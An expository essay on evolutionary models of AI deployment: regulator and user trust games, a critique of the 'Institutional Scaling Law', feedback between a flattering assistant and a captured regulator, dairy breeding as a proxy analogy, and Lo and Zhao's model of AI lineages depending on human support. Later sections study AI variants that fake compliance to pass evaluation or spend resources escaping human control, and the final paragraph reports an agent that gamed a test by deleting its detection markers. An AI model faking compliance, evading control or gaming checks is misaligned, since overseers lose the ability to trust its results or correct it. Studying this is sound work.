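The advice for low-risk races depends on whose losses are counted. The limits stay the same when the racers share the damage from setbacks, but the calculation leaves out users and bystanders. If setbacks also harm them, safe development is better for society over a wider range than the formula gives. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) review such models in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*. They also object that most of the models assume a single winner, although open and commercial AI models might continue to coexist, and that they neglect users' trust.

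### Users who can tell good regulators from bad

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova et al., 2024) adds users and regulators to the developers. Members of each population have two strategies and tend to copy their more successful peers. Users either trust an AI system and use it, or stay away and get nothing. A safe system gives them a benefit b, and an unsafe one gives them εb, where ε can be negative. Developers earn money when users adopt their product but pay c_P to make it safe. Regulators get funding b_R when users adopt AI and pay c_R to enforce the rules. Punishing an unsafe developer costs the regulator a further v and the developer u.

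If x is the share of users who trust, y the share of developers who are safe and z the share of regulators who enforce, the advantage of good conduct is

uxz − c_P for developers, and −c_R − x(1 − y)v for regulators.

Enforcing the rules always leaves a regulator worse off, because it gets the same funding whether it enforces them or not. Regulators therefore stop enforcing, and developers stop paying for safety. Users then accept unsafe products if ε is above zero and abandon AI if it is below zero. Raising the penalty makes no difference, because no regulator imposes it.

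One remedy is to pay regulators a reward for each unsafe developer they catch. This helps but cannot make every developer safe, because regulators earn the reward only while there is someone to catch. Suppose the reward exceeds the cost of punishing by 5, enforcement costs 1, safety costs 1 and the penalty is 2. While all users trust, neither developers nor regulators gain by switching strategy when 20% of developers are unsafe and half of the regulators enforce. Under the replicator equation, the shares circle around these values without settling. At these values, users gain on average from trusting as long as an unsafe product does less than four times as much harm as a safe one does good.

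The other remedy is for users to trust AI only when the regulator has a good reputation. A regulator that fails to enforce the rules then loses its funding. If all developers are safe, enforcing has an advantage of b_R x − c_R, where x is now the share of users who trust on this condition. Good conduct by all three populations can sustain itself if regulators' funding exceeds the cost of enforcement and the penalty exceeds the cost of safety. But it breaks down if too few users trust conditionally or too few regulators enforce. With funding of 4 and the other costs as before, regulators gain from enforcing only if more than a quarter of users trust conditionally. Developers gain from safety only if x multiplied by the share of enforcing regulators is more than one half.

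Alalawi and colleagues assume that a regulator's reputation is public before users decide. In practice, someone has to find out which regulators do their job, and that costs money. A regulator's incentive to do its job also depends on funding that rises with AI use. This fits a private auditor paid for each product better than a government office with a fixed budget, which would lose no funding when users stayed away.

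Users may also stop paying attention once things go well. *Trust or Check?* (2026) defines trust as checking a partner's behaviour less often, and models users and developers who adapt to each other. Checking takes time, so users gain by checking less, but if they stop checking altogether, developers can shift more and more risk onto them. The paper therefore recommends making checks quicker and continuing some even when the record is good.

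### The Institutional Scaling Law

Buyers also bring their own requirements. A bank may insist on auditing a model, and a government may want its data to stay in the country. Baciak and Cellucci (2026), in *The Institutional Scaling Law*, claim that such requirements make the largest models less fit in many organisations. They score a model with N parameters, or weights, as

F = w_C[1 − (N_c/N)^α] + w_T T₀exp(−βN^γ) + w_A(N_r/N)^δ Φ + w_Σ σ.

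The four terms stand for capability, trust, affordability and sovereignty. *Sovereignty* means compliance with a country's own requirements for data, language and law. The w's are the weights a buyer gives the four terms, and they add up to one. As N grows, capability rises but trust and affordability fall, while sovereignty does not depend on size. Φ adjusts affordability for the numerical precision at which the model runs. The other symbols are constants.

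The main result is that fitness rises with model size up to an optimum and then falls. A companion paper, *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski, 2026), puts the optimum at about 140 billion parameters for a Silicon Valley start-up, 45 billion for a regulated European institution and 23 billion for a government with little money in an emerging market. These figures all depend on the assumed curves. Capability has diminishing returns in the formula. With α set at 0.076, doubling the size closes only about 5% of the remaining gap to perfect capability. If the terms for trust and cost fall as size increases, they can eventually outweigh such small gains. If trust rose with size instead, perhaps because larger models made fewer mistakes, only cost would count against large models, and the optimum could be much higher.

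The value of α has some empirical support, since it comes from measurements of how well language models of different sizes predict text. The fall in trust has no comparable support. Baciak and Cellucci argue plausibly that larger models are harder to audit and have more hidden abilities, but they do not measure how trust changes with model size. They call the resulting conflict between capability and trust a theorem, although the theorem assumes that trust falls as models grow.

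Their second theorem multiplies the chances of avoiding an incident in every setting where people use a model, so trust declines exponentially with use. The companion paper applies this to ChatGPT's 700 million weekly interactions. Even if each interaction had only a one-in-a-million chance of an incident, trust after one week would be exp(−700), which is effectively zero. Yet hundreds of millions of people went on using ChatGPT. The formula gives the probability that no incident has ever occurred, which is not the same as trust.

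The papers also claim that a team of small specialised models can beat one large model. The score for a team of K models is F multiplied by 1 + ηρ/√K, where ρ is the fraction of pairs that exchange useful information and η is the efficiency of coordination. In their illustration, three models totalling 12 billion parameters score 0.82 in a European setting, against 0.46 for a single model with 400 billion. But nobody has measured η, and a large enough value would make almost any team win. The multiplier can also raise fitness above its supposed maximum of 1. With η = 1, three fully connected models with a base score of 0.7 would score 1.10.

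Baciak and colleagues cite Claude Code, a programming tool by the AI company Anthropic, as an example of the benefits of coordination. They concede that it runs on one of the largest models, so it doesn't support the claim about small models, for which they say evidence is still emerging. They also argue that countries with different priorities must end up with different models, but they leave out the cost of developing one for each country. Selling one model everywhere with small adjustments could be cheaper.

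The paper leaves full calibration to future work and suggests using procurement records to estimate buyers' weights and safety incidents to estimate the loss of trust. Any estimate of buyers' weights would have to separate a model's size from its price, because a buyer who picks a small model may just want the cheaper one.

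## What happens when variants, proxy and rules all change together

Rules affect which AI models people use, and the models in use affect which rules survive. In the early 1980s Lewontin, the biologist who had listed the conditions for natural selection, objected that his field was ignoring a loop of this kind. Biologists usually described an organism O that adapts to an environment E, while the environment changes for reasons of its own. With d/dt standing for a rate of change, that is

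dO/dt = f(O, E) and dE/dt = g(E).

Lewontin replaced the second equation with

dE/dt = g(O, E),

because organisms also make their surroundings. Beavers that dam a stream, for example, leave their descendants a pond to live in.

Deployed AI models need at least three such equations. Let x be the flattering assistant's share of use, q the weight that the company's proxy gives to an accuracy audit, and s the strictness of the rules on flattery. Then

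dx/dt = F(x, q, s), dq/dt = G(x, q, s) and ds/dt = H(x, q, s).

F is the replicator equation, with fitness that depends on the proxy and any bans. G covers changes to the proxy, whether the company chooses them or a regulator imposes them. H covers how complaints tighten the rules and lobbying loosens them. The equations can't be used to predict anything until someone specifies F, G and H. Simpler models with two quantities show which details matter most.

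### Strategies that change their own payoffs

Lin and Weitz's cycle of cooperators and defectors builds on an earlier model by Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016), in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*. Its two equations are

ε dx/dt = x(1 − x)(r_C − r_D) and dn/dt = n(1 − n)[θx − (1 − x)].

Here x is the share of cooperators and n is the state of the shared resource, from 0 (depleted) to 1 (full). The first equation is the replicator equation for two strategies, whose payoffs r_C and r_D depend on both x and n. In the second, θ is how fast cooperators restore the resource relative to how fast defectors deplete it. If θ is 2, the resource recovers whenever more than a third of the population cooperates. A small ε means that behaviour changes quickly compared with the resource.

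In the simplest version, the advantage switches between cooperation and defection when the resource is half full, and the size of the cycle depends only on where it starts.

Whether the cycle lasts under other payoffs depends on four gains. When the resource is full, one is the gain to the first person who defects and another is the gain from defecting once everyone else has. When the resource is depleted, there are two matching gains from cooperating first and from cooperating last. Call the gains from going first L_full and L_depleted, and the gains from following F_full and F_depleted. If all four are positive, Weitz and colleagues' condition for lasting oscillation amounts to

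F_full × F_depleted > L_full × L_depleted.

In one of their examples, the gains from following are 0.25 and 1.5 and the gains from going first are 0.5 and 0.25. The product of the gains is larger for following (0.375) than for going first (0.125), so few people move early, then nearly everyone moves at once, and the system oscillates. Each swing goes closer to the extremes and stays there longer, so the system can look settled shortly before it turns. In another example, the product is 1.5 for following and 2.85 for going first. People then change their behaviour before the resource reaches an extreme, and the population and the resource settle at intermediate levels.

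Recovery can also fail. If cooperating in a depleted environment benefits people only when others already cooperate, then in the model everyone ends up defecting and the resource runs out, whatever the starting mix of cooperators and defectors. Weitz and colleagues therefore recommend rewarding people who cooperate while others still defect. For AI, this would mean that a company gains customers by being the first to offer a candid assistant when its competitors' assistants flatter users.

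The speed of the feedback, ε, doesn't affect the outcome in this model. Weitz and colleagues varied it from 0.1 to 10 and got the same outcome each time, though by different paths. Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay (2020), in *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks*, show that this is a special case, which holds because the resource in the model changes only in response to people's strategies. Fish stocks, by contrast, regrow and pollution decays even if nobody does anything. When the environment changes on its own in this way and all four gains are positive, cycles still require the condition on the gains, but the environment must also respond slowly enough.

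The limit can be low. In one of their examples, the equations give cycles only if the environment closes its gap at a rate below about 6.5% in the time that a strategy with a payoff advantage of 1 takes to multiply its odds by 2.7. If the environment is faster, it settles. Tilman and colleagues find no cycles at any speed in a simple fishery, because going first and following have equal payoffs, even though overfishing followed by recovery seems like an obvious candidate. Rules on AI probably resemble the pollution more than Weitz's resource, since enforcement budgets lapse and tests go out of date by themselves, and if so, the speed of the response matters.

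### The two assistants and their regulator

Suppose a regulator now sets the audit weight q for the company with the two assistants. As with the fixed proxy, each round multiplies the flattering assistant's odds by exp[5(0.2 − 0.6q)], so its share x grows if q is below one third. The regulator tolerates a flattering share of 20% and adds s(x − 0.2) to q each round. Strictness, s, here means how strongly the regulator reacts to flattery above that level.

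A responsive regulator has an s of 0.2. A regulator captured by the flattering assistant's backers has an s of −0.2, so it weakens the audit by as much as the responsive one would strengthen it. Both cases start with a flattering share of 30% and an audit weight of 0.30. In each round, the changes in the share and the weight depend on their values at the start of that round. All these numbers are illustrative.

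| After round | Responsive: flattering share | Responsive: audit weight | Captured: flattering share | Captured: audit weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 0.300 | 30.0% | 0.300 |
| 1 | 32.1% | 0.320 | 32.1% | 0.280 |
| 2 | 33.0% | 0.344 | 35.7% | 0.256 |
| 3 | 32.3% | 0.370 | 41.2% | 0.224 |
| 4 | 29.9% | 0.395 | 49.3% | 0.182 |

In the first round, the share changes by the same amount in both cases, because the regulator's change to the audit has not yet taken effect. The responsive regulator then raises the audit weight above one third, and flattery starts to decline in round three.

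The share of flattery keeps falling after it reaches 20%, between rounds six and seven, because the audit weight is then about 0.43, well above the one third that would hold the share steady. Flattery falls to 6% in round 13. By then the regulator has been relaxing the audit for several rounds, and it continues to do so until flattery is above 20% again. Flattery next peaks at 56% in round 24, much higher than the first peak. Someone who looked at the figures in round 13 would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

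The swings grow because the regulator acts on slightly old figures. If it used the share at the end of each round instead of the start, small swings around the 20% level would stay about the same size. With figures from the start of the round, they grow by about 5% per round. If the figures are three rounds older still, the regulator leaves the audit alone for the first three rounds, and flattery peaks at 40% instead of 33%. The regulator then overcorrects, raising the audit weight to 0.59, and the flattering share drops below 0.1% by round 19. An equally late response to a false alarm could eliminate a good assistant in the same way.

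A regulator can damp the swings by pulling the audit weight back towards a default. If in each round it also moves the weight a fifth of the way back towards 0.30, small swings shrink by about 5% per round, but flattery settles at a somewhat higher level, about 23%. Stronger enforcement may help too. *Managing ecological thresholds of a risky commons* models a shared resource with inspection and punishment. In that model, cooperation and the resource keep oscillating when punishment is low and inspection is minimal.

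### Lock-in

The captured regulator removes the audit completely by round seven, when the flattering assistant has 87% of the use. The assistant's share then approaches 100%, with no cycle. This is lock-in, because the assistant's spread helped to remove the audit that would have limited it.

A single reform may not undo it. Suppose a scandal in round seven forces the regulator to set the audit weight at 0.5, but flattery's backers keep their influence. Flattery's share falls to 79% over two rounds while the regulator weakens the audit again. By round 11 the share is 90%, higher than before the scandal. A lasting reform would have to change how the regulator responds to flattery, as well as the audit weight.

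Capture also makes small early differences important. With the same captured rule and an initial audit weight of 0.30, a flattering assistant that starts with 16% of the use takes over, while one that starts with 15% eventually disappears. The rule strengthens the audit when the assistant's share is below 20%, as if its backers were too weak to prevent it, but the starting share determines whether this happens soon enough to stop the assistant. Tilman and colleagues find that the outcome similarly depends on the starting point when nobody gains by going first, whether the environment is rich or poor.

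So far the regulator's strictness has stayed constant, but in a fully three-way version it changes too. Suppose the regulator starts out responsive, with an s of 0.2, but the flattering assistant's revenue pays for lobbying that lowers s by 0.2x per round. For six rounds the result resembles the responsive case, with flattery peaking at 33% and falling back to 30%. But s turns negative in round 4, and the audit weight starts to decline in round 5. Flattery reaches 42% in round 10 and 70% in round 12.

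The share of flattering variants doesn't show this until it is well under way. A better early sign would be how the regulator reacts to bad figures, such as whether it still makes the test stricter when complaints rise.

*The Theory of Strategic Evolution* (Vallier, 2025) proposes a stability test for systems with any number of levels. The test starts from a table of how strongly a change at each level disturbs the others, and calculates the table's *spectral radius*, a measure of how much disturbances grow as they pass between levels. Vallier claims that the system is stable only if this number is below 1, and that cycles begin at 1. When two levels affect only each other, the number is the square root of the product of the two effects. Effects of 2 and 0.3 give about 0.77, so one strong link can be harmless if the link back is weak. The result is the same if one of the effects changes sign,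 so the number alone is not enough to distinguish a responsive regulator from a captured one. Anyone using the test on AI would also have to measure each link.

### Fifty years of breeding Holstein cows

In American dairy breeding, people changed a proxy after it had harmed the population they were selecting. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) publishes an index, Net Merit, that estimates the lifetime profit an animal's genes will bring. The index multiplies each trait's predicted value by an economic weight and adds up the results, so these weights play the same role as q.

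USDA added milk yield to its indexes in 1971 (VanRaden, 2004, *Selection on Net Merit to Improve Lifetime Profit*). The unselected herd in Minnesota showed that selection for milk was making cows less fertile. In 1994 USDA added productive life, a measure of how long cows stay in the herd, which selected for fertility indirectly because farmers tend to cull cows that don't conceive. It added fertility itself in 2003.

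The feedback pushed in the right direction, but the first indirect correction took 23 years and the first direct one took 32. It helped that the farmers who sold the extra milk also paid for the cows that failed to conceive. A company that sells a flattering assistant loses nothing directly when a user's business fails, so it has less reason to correct its proxy. Even the dairy correction counts only herd profit, although USDA (2025) acknowledges that healthier or longer-lived cows may also benefit consumers.

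The observed pregnancy rate of American Holsteins fell more slowly from the mid-1990s and began to recover in the early 2000s, according to Ag Proud's *Genetic tools have reversed cow fertility decline*. The timing fits the changes to the index, but farmers were also changing their methods. *Genomic selection and reproductive efficiency in dairy cattle* credits the recovery partly to programmes that synchronise cows' ovulation with artificial insemination. These help a cow conceive sooner without changing her genes. There is no equivalent of the Minnesota experiment for the recovery, so we can't tell from the observed rates alone how much of it came from breeding.

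Estimates of genetic merit help because they are designed to remove the effects of management. García-Ruiz, Cole and colleagues (2016), in *Changes in genetic selection differentials and generation intervals*, examined genetic trends before and after the introduction of genomic selection, in which breeders predict an animal's merit from its DNA. The trends in fertility and productive life were close to zero before genomic selection and became large and favourable afterwards.

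*Genome changes*, however, describes a nearly straight decline in fertility up to 2004. These accounts can plausibly be reconciled if management explains some of the early recovery in observed rates and the broader index stopped the genetic decline more gradually. A straight line over 40 years could also hide a slowdown at the end.

The first official genomic evaluations came out in January 2009, and within a few years most matings used bulls that had only genomic evaluations, according to *Genomic selection in United States dairy cattle*. Genomic selection therefore can't have caused a recovery that began in the early 2000s. UW–Madison Extension's *Cow fertility in the post genomic era* says genomic selection helped stop the decline, but the dates suggest that it mainly sped up improvement in a direction the index had already set.

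It did so by letting breeders judge a bull before his daughters produced milk and by making predictions more reliable. García-Ruiz and colleagues found that the average age of bulls when their breeding sons were born fell from about seven years to less than two and a half. According to UW–Madison Extension, reliability rose by 47–52% for female fertility traits. More reliable predictions matter most for traits with low heritability, such as pregnancy rate. Annual genetic gains rose by 50–100% for milk, fat and protein yield, but three- to fourfold for traits with low heritability.

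Faster breeding speeds up whatever changes the index causes, including harmful ones. If selecting only for milk lowers the pregnancy rate by one percentage point per generation, the rate falls by 0.2 points a year when a generation takes five years and by 0.4 when it takes two and a half. With the 1971 index, genomic selection would probably have made fertility decline faster. The effects of the index and genomic selection therefore can't simply be added together, because genomic selection multiplies the yearly effect of the index.

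The same caution applies to figures for overall progress. CDCB, the American council on dairy cattle breeding, reports that the average annual gain in Net Merit among marketed Holstein bulls rose from $40.33 in 2005–2010 to $79.20 in 2016–2020. But Net Merit is the proxy itself, so this figure would have risen even if the index had left out something important.

The current index no longer lowers fertility much, but it doesn't raise every measure of it. The 2025 version gives 2.1% of its weight to daughter pregnancy rate, the percentage of non-pregnant cows that conceive in a 21-day period, and 13% to productive life. USDA expects a decade of selection on this index to lower the genetic level of daughter pregnancy rate by about 0.2 percentage points and raise two measures of conception rate by more than two points each.

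USDA also publishes a version of the index for grazing herds, whose cows need to calve in the same season. In that version, fertility is worth 2.5 times as much, and the pregnancy rate has 5.6% of the weight. Applying USDA's method to it, with the same overall speed of selection, gives a rise in the pregnancy rate of about 0.4 points a decade instead of a fall.

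## A model of AI lineages that depend on human support

People still decide which AI models keep running. In 1863 the writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat us kindly because their existence would depend on ours. Lo and Zhao model this idea mathematically in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, a draft from November 2026. They find that dependence on people favours beneficial AI systems only if people support those systems more than others, and that this difference in support can disappear as AI and human populations change.

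### Helping people as insurance

In the model, the AI population consists of instances, each of which is a fixed amount of computing power. An instance earns resources, such as revenue, that go toward making more instances in the next cycle of training and deployment. In each cycle it takes one of two actions. The *aligned* action provides a service to people, such as maintaining infrastructure, and uses up a fraction c of the instance's resources. The *self-directed* action puts all the resources into making more instances. Instances inherit from their lineage a probability f of taking the aligned action. Because instances act independently, a fraction f of a large lineage, called its *aligned share*, helps people in every cycle.

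Each cycle has a probability p of a *shared failure* that hits every instance at once, perhaps because of a flaw in common weights or a power outage. Instances then leave successors only if they are restored. *Human restoration* gives each instance that people restore h_H successors. People restore an aligned instance with probability s, their *targeting accuracy*, and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. At s = 0.5 they ignore how an instance behaved, and at s = 1 they restore every aligned instance and no self-directed ones. *Autonomous restoration*, which needs no human help, gives every instance another h_A successors.

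Helping people slows a lineage's growth in normal cycles but gets more of its instances restored after a failure, so it works like insurance. This matters because growth compounds. A lineage's size after many cycles is its starting size multiplied by the growth factor of each cycle, so a single factor of zero ends the lineage. In the long run, the lineage whose growth factors have the highest geometric mean prevails. For two equally common factors, that mean is the square root of their product. *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion* (2021), a separate model of attitudes to risk, uses the same rule for populations whose members all face the same risk.

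The table applies the rule to settings from one of Lo and Zhao's examples. A shared failure occurs in 5% of cycles, and helping uses 10% of resources. Targeting is perfect, and autonomous restoration never occurs. A self-directed instance leaves two successors in a normal cycle, and a restored instance leaves one after a failure.

| Aligned share | Growth factor, normal cycle | Growth factor, shared failure | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
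|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 0 | 1.90 | 0 |
| 10% | 1.98 | 0.10 | 1.89 | 1.71 |
| 50% | 1.90 | 0.50 | 1.83 | 1.78 |
| 100% | 1.80 | 1.00 | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The lineage that never helps has the highest average, but the first failure wipes it out. The lineage that helps half the time does best. If it starts at the same size as the lineage that helps 10% of the time, and failures come at their usual rate, it is about 60 times as large as that lineage after 100 cycles.

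*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares this problem to Kelly betting, in which a gambler's wealth grows fastest when it is divided among the possible outcomes in proportion to their probabilities. In the Lo and Zhao model, the best share of aligned instances is close to the probability of a failure when helping takes nearly all of an instance's resources. The best share is larger when helping takes less.

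### The aligned share that selection favours

Suppose people restore AI instances after failures but give no rewards in normal cycles. A lineage's long-run growth rate, measured as a logarithm, is then

p log[(1 − s)h_H + h_A + f r h_H] + (1 − p) log[m(1 − cf)].

Here m is the number of successors a self-directed instance leaves in a normal cycle, and r = 2s − 1 is how much likelier people are to restore an aligned instance than a self-directed one. Growth is fastest when a little more help would gain as much after failures as it would cost in normal cycles. Solving for that point gives the aligned share that selection favours:

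p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/r.

The share is 0 if the result is below 0 and 1 if it is above 1. The term p/c is the value of the insurance, which rises as failures become more common or helping takes fewer resources. The formula then subtracts one amount for restoration people give to self-directed instances by mistake and another for restoration the lineage can do by itself.

The next table gives the favoured share when failures occur in one cycle in fifty (p = 0.02) and helping uses a tenth of resources (c = 0.10).

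| Targeting accuracy | No autonomous restoration | Autonomous capacity 10% of human capacity | Autonomous capacity 20% of human capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 15% | 4% | 0 |
| 90% | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| 85% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even in the best case, only a fifth of instances help people. That share falls to zero once AI systems' capacity to restore themselves reaches p/[(1 − p)c], or about 0.20, of human capacity, however accurate the targeting. The insurance can therefore lose its value before AI systems become fully independent. Even when AI systems can't restore themselves at all, people have to target correctly more than about 85.5% of the time for any instances to help them.

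If people support AI systems without any preference for those that help them, selection never favours helping. The aligned instances may make people richer and better able to repair AI systems, but people then repair the self-directed rivals just as readily. The helpful lineage bears the whole burden of helping and shares the benefit with its competitors.

Rewards in normal cycles can matter far more than insurance. Suppose targeting accuracy is 90%, autonomous capacity is zero, and people give each instance they choose to reward an extra 10% of its normal successors. With the same p and c, the favoured aligned share rises from 8% to 89%. At 12.5%, the reward offsets the disadvantage of helping even if failures never happen. Companies that sell AI services get paid every month, so this part of the model probably fits their situation better than the part about disasters. But the reward has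 to depend on how much an assistant benefits people, and it doesn't when users pay more for one that flatters them.

The insurance also depends on instances acting independently, so that some are helping whenever a failure occurs, but copies of one model may well behave alike. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao consider the extreme case where all instances in a lineage take the same action in each cycle. The lineage can't hedge by mixing actions, so selection favours either full alignment or none. Under their formula, with p = 0.02, c = 0.10 and perfect targeting, selection favours full alignment only if autonomous capacity is below about 0.6% of human capacity, instead of 20%. With no autonomous capacity, it favours full alignment only if targeting accuracy is at least 99.4%.

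### How the support can weaken

A lineage might invest in its own recovery instead of helping people. Both use resources in normal cycles to gain successors after a failure, so selection favours whichever gains more successors per unit of resources. Helping gains r h_H/c per unit. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, failures occur in 5% of cycles, accuracy is 95%, helping uses 10% of resources and human restoration gives one successor, so helping gains 9 successors per unit. If investing in recovery gains 8.9, the best lineage puts about 4.5% of its resources into helping people and none into its own recovery. If it gains 9.1, the best lineage puts about the same amount into its own recovery instead.

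This change is abrupt, whereas the decline is gradual when autonomous capacity requires no investment. A small improvement in recovery technology could therefore end the incentive to help, even though a slightly smaller one would have had no effect. Lo and Zhao checked the result by simulating 100,000 cycles of selection among about 10,000 combinations of helping and investing.

AI systems can also become less dependent without any new technology. If people can supply only a fixed total amount of restoration, each instance receives less as the AI population grows. Suppose autonomous capacity starts at 1% of human capacity per instance, with perfect targeting and the same p and c as in the table. The favoured aligned share starts at 19%, falls to 10% once the AI population has grown tenfold, and reaches zero after slightly more than twentyfold growth.

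The loss becomes permanent if a self-directed lineage can keep growing without human restoration. If it can't, failures repeatedly shrink the AI population, which makes human help less scarce, and the incentive to help can return. This argument applies to repairs that people must make separately for each instance. A software patch can serve every copy at once, so population growth would not make it scarcer.

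The people who do the targeting may disappear as well. Evaluating AI behaviour takes time and money, but everyone may benefit from better AI. Lo and Zhao divide people into those who target and those who restore AI instances indiscriminately. If both groups benefit equally from aligned AI, targeting is a *public good*, which people can enjoy without contributing to it. Those who target then always do worse than those who don't, and the share of people who target shrinks to zero. Once too few remain, selection among AI lineages no longer favours helping.

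Targeting can survive if the people who do it receive some benefit that others don't. Even then, enough people must already be targeting, because they gain nothing until targeting is common enough to make AI lineages help. With p = 0.02, c = 0.10, no autonomous restoration and perfect accuracy among those who target, at least 71% of people must target before selection favours any alignment.

The private benefit covers the cost only if a larger share of people target, which we can call the *critical mass*. If the benefit at full participation is twice the cost, the critical mass is about 83%. When 80% of people target, the benefit is too small and their share declines, while at 85% it grows towards 100%. As AI affects people's lives more, the private benefit increases and the critical mass falls. It would be about 77% if the benefit at full participation were four times the cost. A population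 that starts slightly below the critical mass can therefore still recover if AI's influence grows quickly enough to bring the critical mass below the share of people still targeting.

In the model, these habits pass from parents to children and spread through differences in population growth, while actual evaluators depend on budgets that can change within a year. Governments can also fund evaluation through taxes, so that nobody benefits without contributing. The free-riding argument is most convincing for evaluation that relies on voluntary effort, such as buyers checking products themselves.

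### Whether the help is enough

Selection may favour some help without favouring enough for people to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned activity raises human population growth, that self-directed activity lowers it, and that both effects strengthen as AI instances become more numerous relative to people. If this influence has no upper limit, the human population needs an aligned share above

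harm/(benefit + harm),

where benefit and harm are the effects of one unit of aligned and self-directed activity. If they are equally large, more than half of AI activity has to help people. The 20% share in the best case above would be enough only if helping did more than four times as much good as self-direction does harm.

When a larger human population can restore more AI instances, population growth raises the favoured aligned share, which in turn helps the population grow further. Decline can also reinforce itself, because AI lineages rely more on their own recovery and help people less as the population shrinks.

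Lo and Zhao simulated a case in which the required aligned share is 32% and AI lineages can partly restore themselves. The favoured share starts below 32% because human restoration capacity is still small, and passes 32% once that capacity is almost six times the AI's own. Until then, the human population is growing towards that point, but the AI population is also growing, which makes the lack of help more harmful. In one run, five shared failures slowed AI growth during the first human generation, and the aligned share passed 32% by the fourth generation. In another run with the same settings but only one early failure, the aligned share fell to zero and the human population shrank.

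Humans prevailed in 52% of 1,000 random sequences of failures. Here, prevailing means that the aligned share passed 32% within ten human generations, after which human growth is certain to continue in the model. The 52% depends on one set of invented numbers, so it is not an estimate of our own chances, but the results show that luck can decide the outcome when everything else is equal.

In this model, AI lineages that can't restore themselves at all can't drive the human population to zero, even if they help too little. When there are fewer people, they restore fewer AIs after failures, so the AI population shrinks and does less harm, and the human population recovers. The two populations may then rise and fall repeatedly, like the cooperators and their shared resource in the earlier models.

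### Penalties and apparent compliance

People can also control AI systems directly, by refusing to deploy or fund the ones they judge to be self-directed. To study this, Lo and Zhao leave out shared failures and rewards and compare four variants. The self-directed variant ignores the rules, while the compliant one uses 10% of its resources to help people. A third variant only appears compliant and uses 15% to pass the evaluation, and a fourth uses 20% to escape human control.

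The penalty π is the fraction of its successors that an instance loses when evaluators judge it to be self-directed. Evaluators misjudge compliant and openly self-directed instances 10% of the time. Relative to a self-directed instance that faces no penalty, the growth factors are 1 − 0.9π for self-direction and 0.9(1 − 0.1π) for compliance. The other two variants avoid the penalty, so their factors stay at 0.85 and 0.80.

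| Penalty π | Growth factor, self-directed | Growth factor, compliant | Variant that spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.89 | Self-directed |
| 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.87 | Compliant |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.82 | Apparently compliant |

Genuine compliance wins only if the penalty is between about 0.123 and 0.556. Below that range, ignoring the rules is worth the risk. Above it, honest variants lose more from occasional wrongful penalties than they would from the extra burden of faking, so apparent compliance spreads. A regulator that responded to bad behaviour by raising the penalty from 0.3 to 0.9 would make things worse, although its evaluations would look better.

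More accurate evaluation widens the range of penalties at which compliance wins. With the same costs and an error rate of 5%, compliance would win at any penalty above about 0.11. At an error rate of 20%, the penalty would have to be between 0.16 and 0.28, and above an error rate of about 27% no penalty would work. Reducing errors is therefore safer than increasing penalties when the evaluator is unsure how accurate its test is.

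The upper limit depends on the strong assumption that evaluators sometimes penalise honest variants but never catch those that fake compliance. If evaluators wrongly cleared honest and faking variants equally often, compliance would win at every penalty above the lower limit, because the example gives it a lower cost than faking. If faking had the lower cost, as it did in the loan model, no penalty would favour genuine compliance in this version. Whether strong penalties backfire therefore depends on the cost of faking and how often evaluators detect it, which may differ between tests.

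People also need to be able to impose the penalty. In another appendix, Lo and Zhao consider how many people would keep skills and services that work without AI. This independence is a disadvantage in normal times but protects people when AI systems fail. If failures are rare, selection favours relying on AI, and the strongest penalty people can impose gets weaker. In their example, the chance of an AI failure during a human generation has to exceed 12% for people to stay independent enough to make compliance worthwhile. More reliable AI could therefore weaken human control without anyone deciding to give it up.

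### After control ends

Suppose penalties have worked and most AI systems really help people. If people then lose control over which systems get copied, selection depends on the support people still provide. If people restore aligned and self-directed instances equally and reward neither, aligned variants give something up to help people and get nothing in return.

When helping takes 5% of resources and failures are rare, each cycle multiplies the ratio of fully aligned to fully self-directed instances by about 0.95. After 50 cycles, which is roughly one human generation at two cycles a year, the ratio falls to 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.077, of its original value. A population that starts 90% aligned would be about 41% aligned by then and 5% after another 50 cycles.

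Erosion stops if people keep giving enough extra support to aligned systems. Selection then moves the population towards the aligned share that this support favours, whatever the share was when control ended. Delay makes recovery harder because aligned variants become rarer before support improves. If they die out, selection can't bring them back. If the penalties had favoured apparent compliance, the good behaviour would vanish as soon as faking it no longer gave systems an advantage, without any change in what the systems had been doing for people.

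### How quickly AI behaviour adjusts

In the results about coexistence and free riding, AI lineages adopt the best aligned share immediately whenever conditions change. In another appendix, Lo and Zhao's simulations of three populations after control ended show that adjustment can be much slower. Selection favoured long-run aligned shares of 48%, 20% and 38%, but the actual share averaged at least 87% in each population over the first 50 cycles. The median time to come within five percentage points of the long-run share ranged from 600 to 2,200 AI generations, or 12 to 45 human generations. At 25 to 30 years per human generation, that is at least 300 years and possibly more than 1,000.

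In the simulations that people won 52% of the time, by contrast, AI behaviour adjusted fully at the start of every human generation. Slower adjustment could have changed the outcomes in either direction. People would have more time to grow if the initial AI population were more aligned than selection favoured, but help might arrive too late if it were less aligned.

Learning could make fast adjustment more plausible. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao simulate an environmental change that leaves only one individual in 10,000 with the best behaviour. They measure how long the population takes to eliminate 99% of its loss in growth. Selection alone takes about 145 generations, and inherited learning takes 22. When an AI agent also tries one variation on its behaviour in each generation and an evaluator measures the improvement, the recovery takes about six generations.

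But if the evaluator rewards the wrong behaviour, trying more variations only gets AI agents to that behaviour sooner. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment in which a self-modifying agent earned a perfect score by removing the markers that the test used to detect a problem, without fixing the problem.

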